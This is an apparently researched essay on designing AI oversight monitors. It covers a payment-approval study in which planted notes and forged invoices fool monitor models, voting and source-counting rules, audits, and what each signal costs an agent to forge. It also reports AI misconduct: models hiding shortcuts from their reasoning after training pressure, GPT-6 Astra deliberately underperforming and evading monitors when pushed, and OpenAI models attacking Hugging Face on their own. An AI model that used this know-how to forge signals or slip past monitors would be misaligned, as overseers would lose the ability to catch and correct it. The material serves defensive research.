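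Zanolini fixed the hypotheses and success criteria before running the tests. A pilot with 2,200 test cases used a single list of sets of monitors that failed together, counting a monitor as failed if an attack fooled it on at least half of the payments. Two of these sets together included all twelve monitors, so under the classical theory no safe and live rule exists. Zanolini stopped there, as planned.

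Three sets approved frauds: the four readers of the invoice, the four of the accounting record and the four of the website. But the sets that blocked correct payments each had eight to ten members, spread across all three sources. Zanolini therefore wrote a new plan with two lists and tested it on 6,560 new cases, with stronger attacks.

The new results confirmed the pattern for fraud. The monitors reliably approved frauds only when the attacker had corrupted their source, and in 99.9% of the fraud cases all the monitors that approved read the same source. This is partly by design, since a monitor can't react to a document it never reads. The result for the justification is more informative because all twelve monitors read it, and no text there got its target to approve more than 8.3% of the frauds used to develop the attacks. Zanolini acknowledges that telling the monitors to compare the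 details field by field probably contributed to this. The model that wrote the attacks was also small.

Getting correct payments blocked was much easier. Zanolini tested 38 notes placed in the justification and aimed at one or two of the models. All 38 made Ministral block at least half of the correct payments, whichever model they were written for. Seventeen did the same to Qwen, nine to Llama and none to Gemma. When Zanolini hid the justification from the monitors, no such attack raised a model's rate of blocked payments more than five percentage points above normal.

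### Counting sources instead of votes

These results suggest a simple rule: make the payment if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different sources. Zanolini compared it with several ways of counting votes. Half of the attacks served to tune the rules, and the other half to test them:

| Rule | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals from at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
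| Votes weighted by each monitor's accuracy | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| At least 5 of 12 approvals | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Majority (at least 7 of 12) | 0% | 57.1% |
| All 12 must approve | 0% | 99.3% |

Simple vote counts do badly because one attack requires a high threshold and the other requires a low one. A forged source can produce four approvals for a fraud, so the threshold has to be at least five. But a note that misleads eight monitors leaves only four to approve a correct payment. The source rule can execute that payment if the remaining four read different sources, and still refuse the fraud.

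The difference between 0.9% and 7.4% exceeded the minimum of five percentage points set in advance. It shrank to between 3.6 and 5.3 points when Zanolini tuned the rules on all but one model family and tested them on attacks against the remaining one. A single monitor's mistake can also defeat the source rule by adding a second source to a forged one. Requiring two approvals from outside any one source eliminated the remaining approvals of fraud, but it blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

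### The failed worst-case test

Zanolini had also predicted that the twelve monitors would meet the condition for a safe and live rule, but they did not. One note, developed against Gemma, made ten of them block correct payments. The two that still approved both read the invoice, and a forged invoice could make the same two approve a fraud. As in the example with three monitors, no rule can separate these cases. The plan required Zanolini to report this as a negative result, even though the source rule performed well on average.

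Adding a thirteenth monitor restored the condition. This monitor was a rule engine that compared each payment with the accounting record, and no note could influence it. Under the attack that had broken the condition, the approving monitors now read two sources. The source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments with the thirteenth monitor added, compared with 5.8% for the best vote count. Zanolini had also planned this test in advance.

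An attacker who forges the accounting record can still make the rule engine block a correct payment, and might at the same time persuade every language model to block it. To withstand one forged record, a company needs three monitors that can't be persuaded, each with its own independent record, so that two still approve the payment. To withstand b forged records, it needs 2b + 1 such monitors.

Zanolini later ran part of the pilot on larger models, without fixing hypotheses in advance. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra gave a wrong verdict only when their own source contained false payment details. Gemini 4 Argon also blocked one correct payment because of a planted notice. DeepSeek-V3.2 was much easier to influence, and notes in the justification made it block 45% of correct payments. Attacks that DeepSeek wrote specifically for Opus changed none of 640 verdicts, though Zanolini spent only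 about $76 in total on attacks against Opus.

Opus had a different weakness. It blocked 30% of correct payments when the invoice contained a line that looked like a trace of tampering, while Astra, Argon and DeepSeek blocked none. Such caution about one source is enough to block a correct payment if the rule needs all three sources, whereas a rule that needs only two can still approve it.

All these tests used invented payments that a monitor could check against independent records. Similar results seem likely for refunds or changes of bank details, but less so for judgements such as whether an e-mail is appropriate. Zanolini also concedes that if all three sources were structured records, three rule engines could replace the language models. The models are needed to find the amount in an e-mail or judge whether a payment makes sense.

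### The worked example with sources

In the worked example, the original rule sends an action to review exactly when at least two of its three signals look bad. This makes it a majority vote among the record check (A), the justification (B) and the written reasoning (C). The agent writes both B and C, so it has two of the three votes.

Suppose the overseer combines the two texts into one vote, which counts as clean if either text looks clean, and lets an action skip review only if both that vote and the record check are clean. The monitor then reviews the same actions as under the one-way rule, including about 148 harmless ones in every 10,000, but an alarm from the record check now triggers a review even if both texts are forged.

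The agent's text is still a poor second source, because a scheming agent already controls it. If the agent could also forge the record, nothing would be left to expose it. A company with more records could do better by checking each action against three of them and reviewing the action if at least two checks raise an alarm. If each check were as accurate as A and their errors were independent, the company would catch 97.2% of bad actions and review only about 3 in every 10,000 harmless ones. If the adversary always forged one record, the company would still catch 81%. To be certain of avoiding review, the adversary would have to forge two records, which takes 40 units of effort if each takes 20. In practice the errors would hardly be independent, since a new supplier may be missing from all three records.

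### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

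Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such overlap into a number of independent votes. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. Kohli asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagreed, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7.

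An average correlation can't show how often all the judges fail at once. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and any two of them are both wrong a quarter of the time, as if they were independent. With those figures, all three could be wrong together a quarter of the time, with exactly one wrong otherwise, or they could never all be wrong, with exactly two wrong three quarters of the time and none wrong otherwise. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) therefore recommends measuring joint failures directly. It found that 17 models all failed on 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics test, while each of 130 science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models.

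The errors two monitors share in ordinary use are also a poor guide to whether they will fail together under attack. In Zanolini's second study, the rate at which two monitors failed together under attack had a rank correlation of 0.70 with whether they shared a source, 0.01 with whether they used the same model family, and −0.11 with how often they made the same mistakes without an attack. An overseer who wants to know which signals an adversary can forge together should therefore start by tracing each signal to its source.

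### When agreement is suspicious

If signals may share a hidden fault, perfect agreement can even lower confidence. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, illustrate this with police line-ups. They assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In 1% of cases the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and every witness then has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or not. If the suspect was as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, their model gives:

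| Witnesses, all of whom identify the suspect | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 13 | 52% |

Even if a suspect is guilty, thirteen witnesses at a fair line-up would almost never all recognise him. If all thirteen do, that is much better evidence that the line-up was biased than that he is guilty. Gunn and colleagues point out that the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted defendants whom all its judges had found guilty, and their model suggests that this practice made statistical sense.

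Agreement between signals is suspicious only if good actions usually produce mixed signals. In the worked example, both of the agent's texts look clean on most good actions, so two clean texts are not unusual. But suppose a monitor runs twenty independent checks on the agent's text, and each comes back clean on 90% of good actions. All twenty would come back clean on only 12% of good actions. If an adversary always forged all twenty, a perfect result would multiply the odds that an action is bad by about 8. Penalising perfect results would again reward adversaries for leaving flaws, so it seems better to limit the total credit given to checks on one source.

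## Secret rules, random audits and retraining

A company that wants to keep a compensatory rule might try to protect it by hiding the weights, varying them at random, or refitting them whenever adversaries adapt.

### Keeping the rule secret

Security engineers generally assume that an adversary will find out how a system works. Cryptographers know this as Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, apply the same idea to classifiers and advise designers to assume they can keep very little fully secret.

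Hiding a rule can still reduce gaming. In the Kenyan experiment, disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that publishing part of a rule can be better than publishing all of it. In a version of one of its examples, two thirds of applicants are qualified and have reading 1, and the rest are unqualified and have reading 2. Acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's payoff, and switching from 2 to 1 subtracts 0.75. If the designer announces that only reading 1 passes, every unqualified applicant switches and a third of the decisions are wrong. If the designer keeps the same rule but reveals only that one of the two readings passes, and applicants think each equally likely, they gain nothing by switching. Everyone then keeps their true reading, and every decision is correct. In *Ambiguous Strategic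 Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), the designer learns the rule together with the set of possible rules to publish.

Secrecy can also hurt the designer. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a bank that raises its approval threshold to allow for gaming but keeps the threshold secret. Applicants estimate it from the bank's decisions about other people. The "price of opacity" is the bank's error rate when the rule is hidden minus its error rate when the same rule is published.

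A secret rule can cause many errors even if applicants guess it almost correctly. Suppose a college wants students with a true score of at least 60, and everyone can add up to 20 points through test preparation, so the college sets the bar at 80. If applicants believe the bar is 79, they prepare just enough to reach 79, and the college rejects every qualified applicant with a true score below 80. If they believe it is 81, the only qualified applicants who give up are those with true scores below 61, and the rest still pass.

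Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding a rule causes more errors than publishing it whenever hiding it changes the decision for a share of applicants more than twice the published rule's error rate. When the two decisions differ, exactly one is right. The published rule makes too few errors to be wrong in half of these cases, so the hidden rule must be wrong in most of them.

They also simulated applicants' responses using 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper. When applicants had only a few past decisions to learn from, secrecy lowered the bank's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 decisions each, it still lowered accuracy by about 4 points. In other cases, secrecy helped. Ball suggests that the effect varies partly because secrecy helps if it makes gaming less rewarding for everyone equally, but can do harm if people form different beliefs about the rule and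 so distort their readings unevenly.

The harm in these examples falls on honest people who have to guess how far to raise their readings. An agent doing honest work seldom has to raise anything, so a company probably loses less by hiding its monitor's weights than a bank would. The company should still tell agents what a good justification contains, such as a purchase order number.

A more serious problem is that secrecy becomes less effective over time. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) simulated subjects who pool what they learn from past decisions, with 5% of the reports wrong. On credit card fraud data, a hidden fixed rule did well at first, but within 100 pooled observations it was no more accurate than if it had been published. Many copies of one agent could gather that many observations very quickly if they had a way to share them. In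 the worked example, secrecy would hardly help even at the start, because an adversary only has to guess that clean texts count in its favour.

### Choosing the rule at random

A random rule can work even if the adversary knows the odds. Braverman and Garg (2020) give a simple example in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*. Half of the applicants are qualified and have a high reading, and the other half are unqualified and have a low one. Turning a low reading into a high one costs 0.5, and acceptance is worth 1. If only high readings pass, all the unqualified applicants get one, and half of the decisions are wrong. The designer can't require a higher reading because none exists, and no other fixed rule does better.

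Suppose the designer accepts every high reading and half of the low ones, chosen at random. A high reading then raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by only 0.5, which is not enough to make it worth changing anything to get one. Nobody does, and 75% of the decisions are correct.

The designer will be tempted to break this promise, because once everyone has kept their true reading, accepting only the high ones would give the right answer every time. Braverman and Garg prove that, for rules based on a single reading, this temptation exists whenever a random rule beats every fixed one. Another drawback for a monitor is that the rule discourages forgery by letting half of the plainly suspicious actions through.

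Geary and Gouk instead toss a coin between two complete rules for each decision. An applicant who can game either rule, but not both, passes only half the time and may decide not to try. The best mixture is never worse than the best fixed rule, because the designer can give one rule all the probability. In experiments on three data sets, mixing two decision trees raised accuracy by up to 8, 13 and 15 percentage points, depending on how hard gaming was. When gaming was very easy or very hard, mixing gained nothing. Using more than two trees added little.

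So choosing at random between the agent's justification and its written reasoning would achieve very little, because an adversary can easily forge both. The monitor needs to randomize whether a signal that is hard to forge determines the verdict.

Experiments with spam filters are weak evidence for randomness, though they are sometimes taken as support for it. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) models a filter and a spammer that move at the same time. The filter draws its word weights from one probability distribution, the spammer draws altered messages from another, and each side chooses its distribution to do as well as possible against the other's. The researchers tested the resulting filter on a public collection of emails from 2007, at a false alarm rate of 1%. Without attacks, it did about as well as an ordinary linear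 filter. As simulated spammers changed more words, it detected more spam than the linear filter did.

Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute this to more even weights, which force a spammer to change more words. A filter designed for worst-case changes, with no randomness, also had more even weights and held up better. Uncertainty could not have deterred the simulated spammers, because they knew the filter exactly.

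Ball proves that no random linear score beats the best fixed one. In the earlier scholarship example, the best weight for the test score was 0.424. Suppose the college instead chooses between 0.224 and 0.624 by coin toss. Each extra point still gains applicants the same amount on average, so they drill as much as before. The coin toss only adds noise to the offers, and the mean squared error rises from 0.544 to 0.631.

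This doesn't contradict Braverman and Garg, because the rewards in the two models differ. Ball's borrowers get slightly better terms for every extra point and are assumed not to mind risk, so only the average weight matters to them. Braverman and Garg's applicants get all or nothing, so a lower chance of success can make the effort pointless. Ball notes that random weights could also discourage people who do mind risk.

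A monitor that allows or stops an action is closer to Braverman and Garg's model. Its designer often can't demand cleaner texts either, since an honest agent's texts may already be as clean as possible. Training is probably closer to Ball's model, because it adjusts an AI to the average of many rewards. If a developer randomly varied the penalty for suspicious-looking reasoning, the AI might therefore conceal about as much as it would under a fixed penalty of the same average size.

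### Refitting the rule after each round of gaming

Retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found for padded spam. Biggio and colleagues describe the usual result as a reactive arms race, in which the designer retrains on each new attack and the adversary then looks for another. They recommend simulating likely attacks before deployment, which slows each of the adversary's steps.

Refitting can go wrong even if the designer has perfect data. Suppose the college in the scholarship example starts with the weight that ignores drilling. After each round, it calculates the best weight for the scores it has just received and announces that weight for the next round. The weights then develop as follows:

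| Round | Original stakes | Stakes five times as high | Stakes ten times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.121 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 0.455 | 0.422 | 0.468 |
| 4 | 0.453 | 0.155 | 0.042 |
| 19 | 0.453 | 0.302 | 0.456 |
| 20 | 0.453 | 0.234 | 0.044 |

With the original stakes, the college's weight on the scores settles almost at once. At five times the stakes, it is still swinging after twenty rounds, and at ten times it never settles. A high weight makes everyone drill, so the scores look worthless and the college nearly ignores them. Applicants then stop drilling, the scores look excellent, and the college trusts them again. The average error of this cycle is about 2.9, compared with 1 if the college ignores the scores and 0.80 if it commits to the best fixed weight.

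Smaller steps prevent the swings. Ball notes that the process converges in the credit-scoring model if both sides adjust continuously. In the example, moving halfway to the newly fitted weight each time is enough. But the resulting stable weight is still less accurate than the lower weight that Frankel and Kartik recommend committing to.

The worked example has a similar cycle. Suppose the overseer always learns afterwards which actions were bad. The refitted monitor stops giving weight to clean texts, the adversary stops forging them, and the next refit gives them weight again. The monitor catches 0% of bad actions in one round and 90% in the next, although a fixed strict rule would catch 90% every time.

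In practice the overseer may not get that far, because bad actions with forged signals count as good in the new training data if nobody notices them.

### Where to spend a limited number of audits

Random audits can supply the missing data. Suppose the overseer tosses a coin for each action to choose between the original rule and the one-way rule. The two rules differ only when the record check (A) raises an alarm but both texts look clean, so the overseer in effect audits half of those cases.

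Such cases make up 0.855% of good actions, so the audits add about 0.43 reviews per 100 good actions. If the adversary always forges both texts, 90% of bad actions fall into this group, and the audits catch half of those, or 45% of all bad actions. Checking all actions at random, with the same number of reviews per 100 good actions, would catch only 0.43% of the forged bad actions.

The next table is based on four assumptions: reviewers recognise every bad action, they stop it in time, the company shuts the agent down the first time it is caught, and the record check's mistakes are independent from one action to the next.

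| Audits | Extra harmless actions in review, per 10,000 actions | Chance that one forged bad action succeeds | Chance that ten in a row succeed | Average number of successes before the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks of all actions | 42 | 99.6% | 96% | 233 |
| Half of A's alarms with two clean texts | 42 | 55% | 0.3% | 1.2 |
| All of A's alarms with two clean texts | 85 | 10% | almost 0% | 0.1 |

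An agent that skims a little money from many payments therefore has almost no chance of escaping the targeted audits for long, and if it is caught early, it forfeits all its later gains. Ignoring the effort of forging, a 45% chance of detection deters an agent if the loss from being caught is more than about 1.2 times the gain from succeeding. With random checks of all actions, the loss would have to be more than 233 times the gain.

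Neither calculation is very reassuring if an agent is trying to delete a company's only backups. The agent has to succeed only once, and may not be deterred by what happens to it afterwards. It has a 55% chance of succeeding under the audits, and discovering the deletion the next day doesn't restore the data.

The overseer should therefore audit actions that could do irreversible harm at a higher rate than others. Suppose one action in ten is of this kind, and the record check is equally accurate on all actions. Reviewing every alarm on these actions takes about 8 of the 42 reviews of harmless actions. The remaining 34 are enough to audit 44% of the other cases, instead of 50%. The chance of catching a bad action rises from 45% to 90% when the harm could be irreversible, and falls from 45% to 40% otherwise.

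The audits also let the overseer estimate how often the adversary forges. About 2% of the audited actions should be bad if nobody forges, and about half if the adversary always forges both texts. The overseer can tell these cases apart with a few dozen audits.

The draw for audits must be unpredictable. Geary and Gouk warn that randomisation is credible only if the designer draws as announced, which may require outside auditing. If an agent withdraws an action and resubmits it, the overseer should keep the result of the first draw. Otherwise the agent could keep resubmitting until it escaped an audit.

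Some checks should still go to actions that raise no alarm. A record check that misses one payment to a fraudulent supplier will probably miss the next one too, so the table understates the risk from an adversary who finds such a gap. Only checks on actions that raise no alarm can reveal the gap, and they take a lot of work. Auditing 1% of the actions on which all three signals look clean would add about 84 reviews of harmless actions per 10,000 actions.

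## What the signals of an AI monitor cost to forge

The worked example used invented costs: 1 unit of effort to forge the agent's justification, 2 for its written reasoning and 20 for the record check. For real monitors, researchers have measured parts of these costs for some signals and almost nothing for others. The table lists the five main kinds of signal:

| Signal | Who produces it | Who else could change it | What a change costs the agent | How a defender could estimate that cost |
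|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about itself | the agent | anyone whose text the agent reads; the developer, through training | almost nothing, unless someone checks | test how well the model can write to order |
| Written reasoning | the agent, while it works | the developer, through training | success on tasks that need the reasoning | compare success with and without open reasoning |
| Visible actions | the agent, with a log from its tools | anyone who can plant instructions | part of what the action would have achieved | test how much the model can do under a monitor |
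| Internal activations | the model's own computation | the developer, through training and updates | mostly unknown | retest the probe on each version of the model |
| Records of other systems | other software and staff | anyone with write access | a break-in or an accomplice, and the risk of discovery | review permissions and pay testers to try |

### Statements

The main risk of making a false statement is that someone will check it. A defender can roughly estimate how freely a model shapes its text by giving it simple instructions about form and counting how often it follows them. OpenAI published such a test, CoT-Control, in March 2026. CoT stands for chain of thought, the usual name for written reasoning. The test has more than 13,000 tasks, with instructions such as avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters.

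According to the website Greverse, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 61.9% of the time in its answers but only 2.7% of the time in its reasoning. This supports the assumption that reasoning is harder to forge than a justification, at least for that model. The test is crude, though, because a model that can't keep its reasoning in lower-case letters may still be able to leave out an awkward fact.

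### Why hard tasks make reasoning harder to hide

Models often leave out of their reasoning what really determined their answers, and some researchers concluded that the reasoning was useless as evidence. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, disagree. They write for the AGI safety team at Google DeepMind, and point out that these omissions tend to occur on easy tasks, where the model could have found the answer without writing anything. For hard tasks they rely on what they call the necessity argument:

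1. A model can carry out only a limited chain of computing steps before it writes the next word.
2. A hard task needs a longer chain, so the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later.
3. The written reasoning must therefore contain information that the model needed for the task.
4. A model that leaves this information out will do worse at the task.

Forging the reasoning then lowers the agent's performance, but even a large loss doesn't necessarily deter an adversary. Suppose an agent's harmful plan works 80% of the time when it reasons openly, and the monitor stops 90% of the plans it can follow in the reasoning. The agent then succeeds 8% of the time. If hiding its reasoning lowers the plan's success rate to 30%, the agent still succeeds almost four times as often as when it reasons openly, assuming that no other signal gives it away. Hiding stops being worthwhile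 only when the success rate falls below 8%. So a defender should measure how much the model can still do without revealing its plan, as well as how much performance it loses.

Shah and Farquhar report that their team's experiments confirmed the argument. They also say that it doesn't cover easy tasks, and the harmful part of a job can be easy even if the rest is hard. An agent may need pages of reasoning to reconcile a company's accounts but none to enter a different account number.

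The argument also shows only that the information is somewhere in the text, not that a person or a monitor could understand it. In practice, models mostly reason in ordinary language because they learned from text that people wrote, but the argument doesn't guarantee that this will continue. The team has built an automatic rater to measure how readable the reasoning is.

The remaining limit is that some designs let a model do more work between written words. The team measures this as "opaque serial depth", roughly the longest chain of steps a model can complete without writing anything readable. As this depth increases, fewer tasks count as hard.

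Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested this with models that run through the same layers several times for each word. In five of their eight tasks, they gave the model the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, and checked whether its reasoning showed that it had relied on the guess, even when they had told it not to mention this. A score of 100% means that the reasoning showed this at least as often as the guess must have changed the model's answer.

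When Wang and colleagues doubled the number of passes from four to eight in the smaller of two models, the score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. It hardly changed on the other five tasks. The extra concealment came with little loss of performance on most tasks. They found no evidence that looped models are generally harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Both models in the main test were very small, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest models.

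### The Gemini training accident

In the Google training run already described, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google had mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

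In the passage Cheng quotes, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also states that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. Anyone who judged the model by its words would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse.

If the 26% is a fair measure of how often the model took shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end:

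| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

Unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, but mentioned ones fell by only about 10%, while telltale words fell by 61%. A monitor that checked what the reasoning meant would still have found most of the shortcuts, but one that counted telltale words would have lost most of its signal. How hard a signal is to forge therefore depends partly on how the monitor measures it.

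The accident is also a rough measure of relative difficulty, since it was evidently easier for the model to write less about its shortcuts than to take fewer of them.

### Visible actions

Actions are harder for an agent to forge than text, as long as the log comes from the tool that carried them out and not from the agent's own summary, which is also text. An agent can describe a transfer however it likes, but the money still has to leave the account. To make the action itself look harmless, the agent generally has to give up part of what the action would have achieved or accept a greater risk of failure.

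Signals are easier to forge if the reviewer can't tell what an action does. Most people can understand a payment to an unknown account, but it may take an expert to notice what is wrong with a small change to a large program. Forging is also likely to get easier as models become more capable than the people and monitors that check them.

Shah and Farquhar's team uses what it calls stealth evaluations to estimate roughly how much a monitor hinders an adversary. These measure what harm a model could do if nobody monitored it, and whether it can escape a monitor when the task needs difficult reasoning. The estimate is the gap between the two.

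These tests measure ability. The team also runs honeypot evaluations, which test whether a model would use that ability by giving it an opportunity for sabotage in a realistic situation taken from actual use. The results are more relevant to q, the chance that an adversary forges, than to the cost of forging. Shah and Farquhar think that honeypots could catch early schemers but probably not very competent ones. Honeypots can also exaggerate the danger. In one case, Gemini behaved worse when it recognised a test, because it treated the test as one of strategic skill.

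A model may not try its hardest when tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when the company pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it. If a model did this in a test of forging, the defender would conclude that forging is harder than it is. The measured difficulty is therefore best treated as an upper limit.

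### What internal activations add

Activations are the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. The agent has no obvious way to edit them as it edits a sentence, so probes appeal to anyone worried about forged text. However, Gao proves that activations add no information for a monitor that has all the text the model has processed and unlimited ability to analyse it. The model computes its activations from that text, so such a monitor could in principle do the same.

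A probe therefore isn't an independent source of facts. If an attacker forges an invoice, the model computes its activations from the forged invoice. The probe may help predict what the model will do next, but it can't show whose bank account is on the invoice unless the text indicates this. In the terms used for the payment-approval study, the probe and a monitor that reads the same e-mail share a source.

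Real monitors have limited ability, so a probe can still help them. Gao compared a monitor that used only visible text, one that used only activations, and one that used both. The table shows the share of positive cases that each detected, with thresholds set in advance to keep false alarms below 5% or 10%:

| What the monitor predicts | Limit on false alarms | Text only | Activations only | Both |
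|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 5% | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 10% | 66.6% | 64.6% | 74.2% |
| Whether the model will refuse | 5% | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Whether the model will refuse | 10% | 74.1% | 77.8% | 78.2% |
| Whether an agent will carry out planted instructions | 5% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Whether an agent will carry out planted instructions | 10% | 57.9% | 52.6% | 57.9% |

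Adding activations clearly helped at the 5% limit for high-stakes requests and at both limits for refusals. The improvement for high-stakes requests at the 10% limit could be due to chance. The largest gain was for high-stakes requests, where the text monitor was weakest because it used only the wording. In the other two tests, it also had forecasts from a larger language model. Part of the largest gain may therefore come from comparison with a weak text monitor.

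For planted instructions, which are closest to the problem of an AI monitor, activations added nothing. The monitors also raised false alarms on 19% to 20% of the test cases, about twice the nominal 10% limit. That test covered only one fairly small model and few positive cases, so it is weak evidence against probes in general. None of Gao's tests included an adversary who adapted to the probe, so the difficulty of forging this signal remains largely unmeasured.

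A fourth test, of an agent that used business software in a web browser, produced no usable alarm at all because it had too few harmless cases for setting a threshold. Suppose a designer sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases. The threshold is too low for a 5% limit if all m cases happen to fall below the level that 5% of harmless cases exceed. The chance of this is

0.95^m,

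which drops below 5% only when m is at least 59. Gao had 23 cases. A limit of 10% needs 29 harmless cases, and a limit of 1%, the false alarm rate of the record check in the worked example, needs 299. These must be separate tasks, because many steps of one task don't count as independent cases.

Training can also affect internal signals, so they can lose their value just as written reasoning can. Even routine updates can make the probes that read these signals less reliable. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, then updated the models without retraining the probes. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning, further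 training for a particular purpose, did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for private information were affected most and probes for refusals least.

Most of the information was still there after fine-tuning, but the model represented it somewhat differently. In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 damaged probes by realigning them with the new activations, without newly labelled examples. So retesting a probe matters more than replacing it. These changes were accidental, though, and the same repair might fail on changes caused by an adversary.

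### Records of other systems

How hard it is to forge a record depends mostly on permissions. An agent that maintains the supplier list as part of its job can forge the record check with almost no effort, while an agent that can only read the list must break in or go through someone who has access. A defender can start by listing everyone and everything that can write to the record, including the sources it copies data from. Paid testers can then try to alter it, and the easiest route they find sets an upper limit on how hard the record is to forge. The defender should also ask who would notice a change, because a false entry in a ledger that an accountant checks every week is riskier for the forger than one in a log that nobody reads.

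How hard a signal is to forge also depends on the agent's skill. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It may therefore be able to reach records that earlier agents couldn't. The assumption that the record check is hard to forge is safest for records on systems that the agent can't reach at all.

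### Evidence that people can understand

Evidence that is hard to forge can still fail to persuade people. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a tool that analyses a model's internals and reports that an action would have terrible consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident. People can't understand how the action would cause those consequences, even after an explanation. Redwood expects that such a report wouldn't convince the people who matter to take a costly step such as withdrawing the model, even if the tool had excellent scientific support. To convince them, the evidence probably has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

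This prediction about people is open to doubt, because juries convict on DNA matches that few jurors could check themselves. But a laboratory can test its method on samples of known origin, and a model known to be scheming is much harder to obtain. Shah and Farquhar consider evaluations that would withstand a deceptive model very important but apparently intractable. Until someone can show how often a deception probe is right about real schemers, it seems reasonable to be sceptical of an alarm from the probe alone.

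Redwood Research still sees several uses for internal signals. They can help people find a situation where the model does something plainly bad, although a hard enough search might make any model look bad. The signals can also support one explanation of suspicious behaviour over another. A company could commit in advance to act on a certain reading, and its staff could take more precautions even if the evidence wouldn't convince outsiders.

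For a monitor, this suggests using different evidence for different decisions. An alarm from a probe can be enough to send one payment to review, but people need much more persuading to shut down a product that earns a company money. The record check is hard to forge, and it is also persuasive because anyone can understand that a payee isn't on the supplier list.

Written reasoning is easy to understand, so its decline does more harm than its role in raising alarms would suggest. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Fortune that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, 2026). A probe's alarm could have drawn attention to the attack but would have explained much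 less.

### New estimates for each model generation

How hard a signal is to forge depends partly on the model, so an estimate for one generation may be wrong for the next. Written reasoning is the clearest example. Bishop (2026) reported that when OpenAI introduced CoT-Control in March 2026, the 13 models it tested followed instructions about their reasoning only 0.1% to 15.4% of the time. According to the news site Forkast, the later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1%, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 60.9%. An overseer relying on the March figures would have greatly overestimated how hard Astra's reasoning was to shape.

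OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks when told to. The company has found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit the necessity argument. But *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, disputes the company's confidence that Astra can't hide its reasoning this way. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card also reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol at most output lengths, so shorter output can't be the whole explanation.

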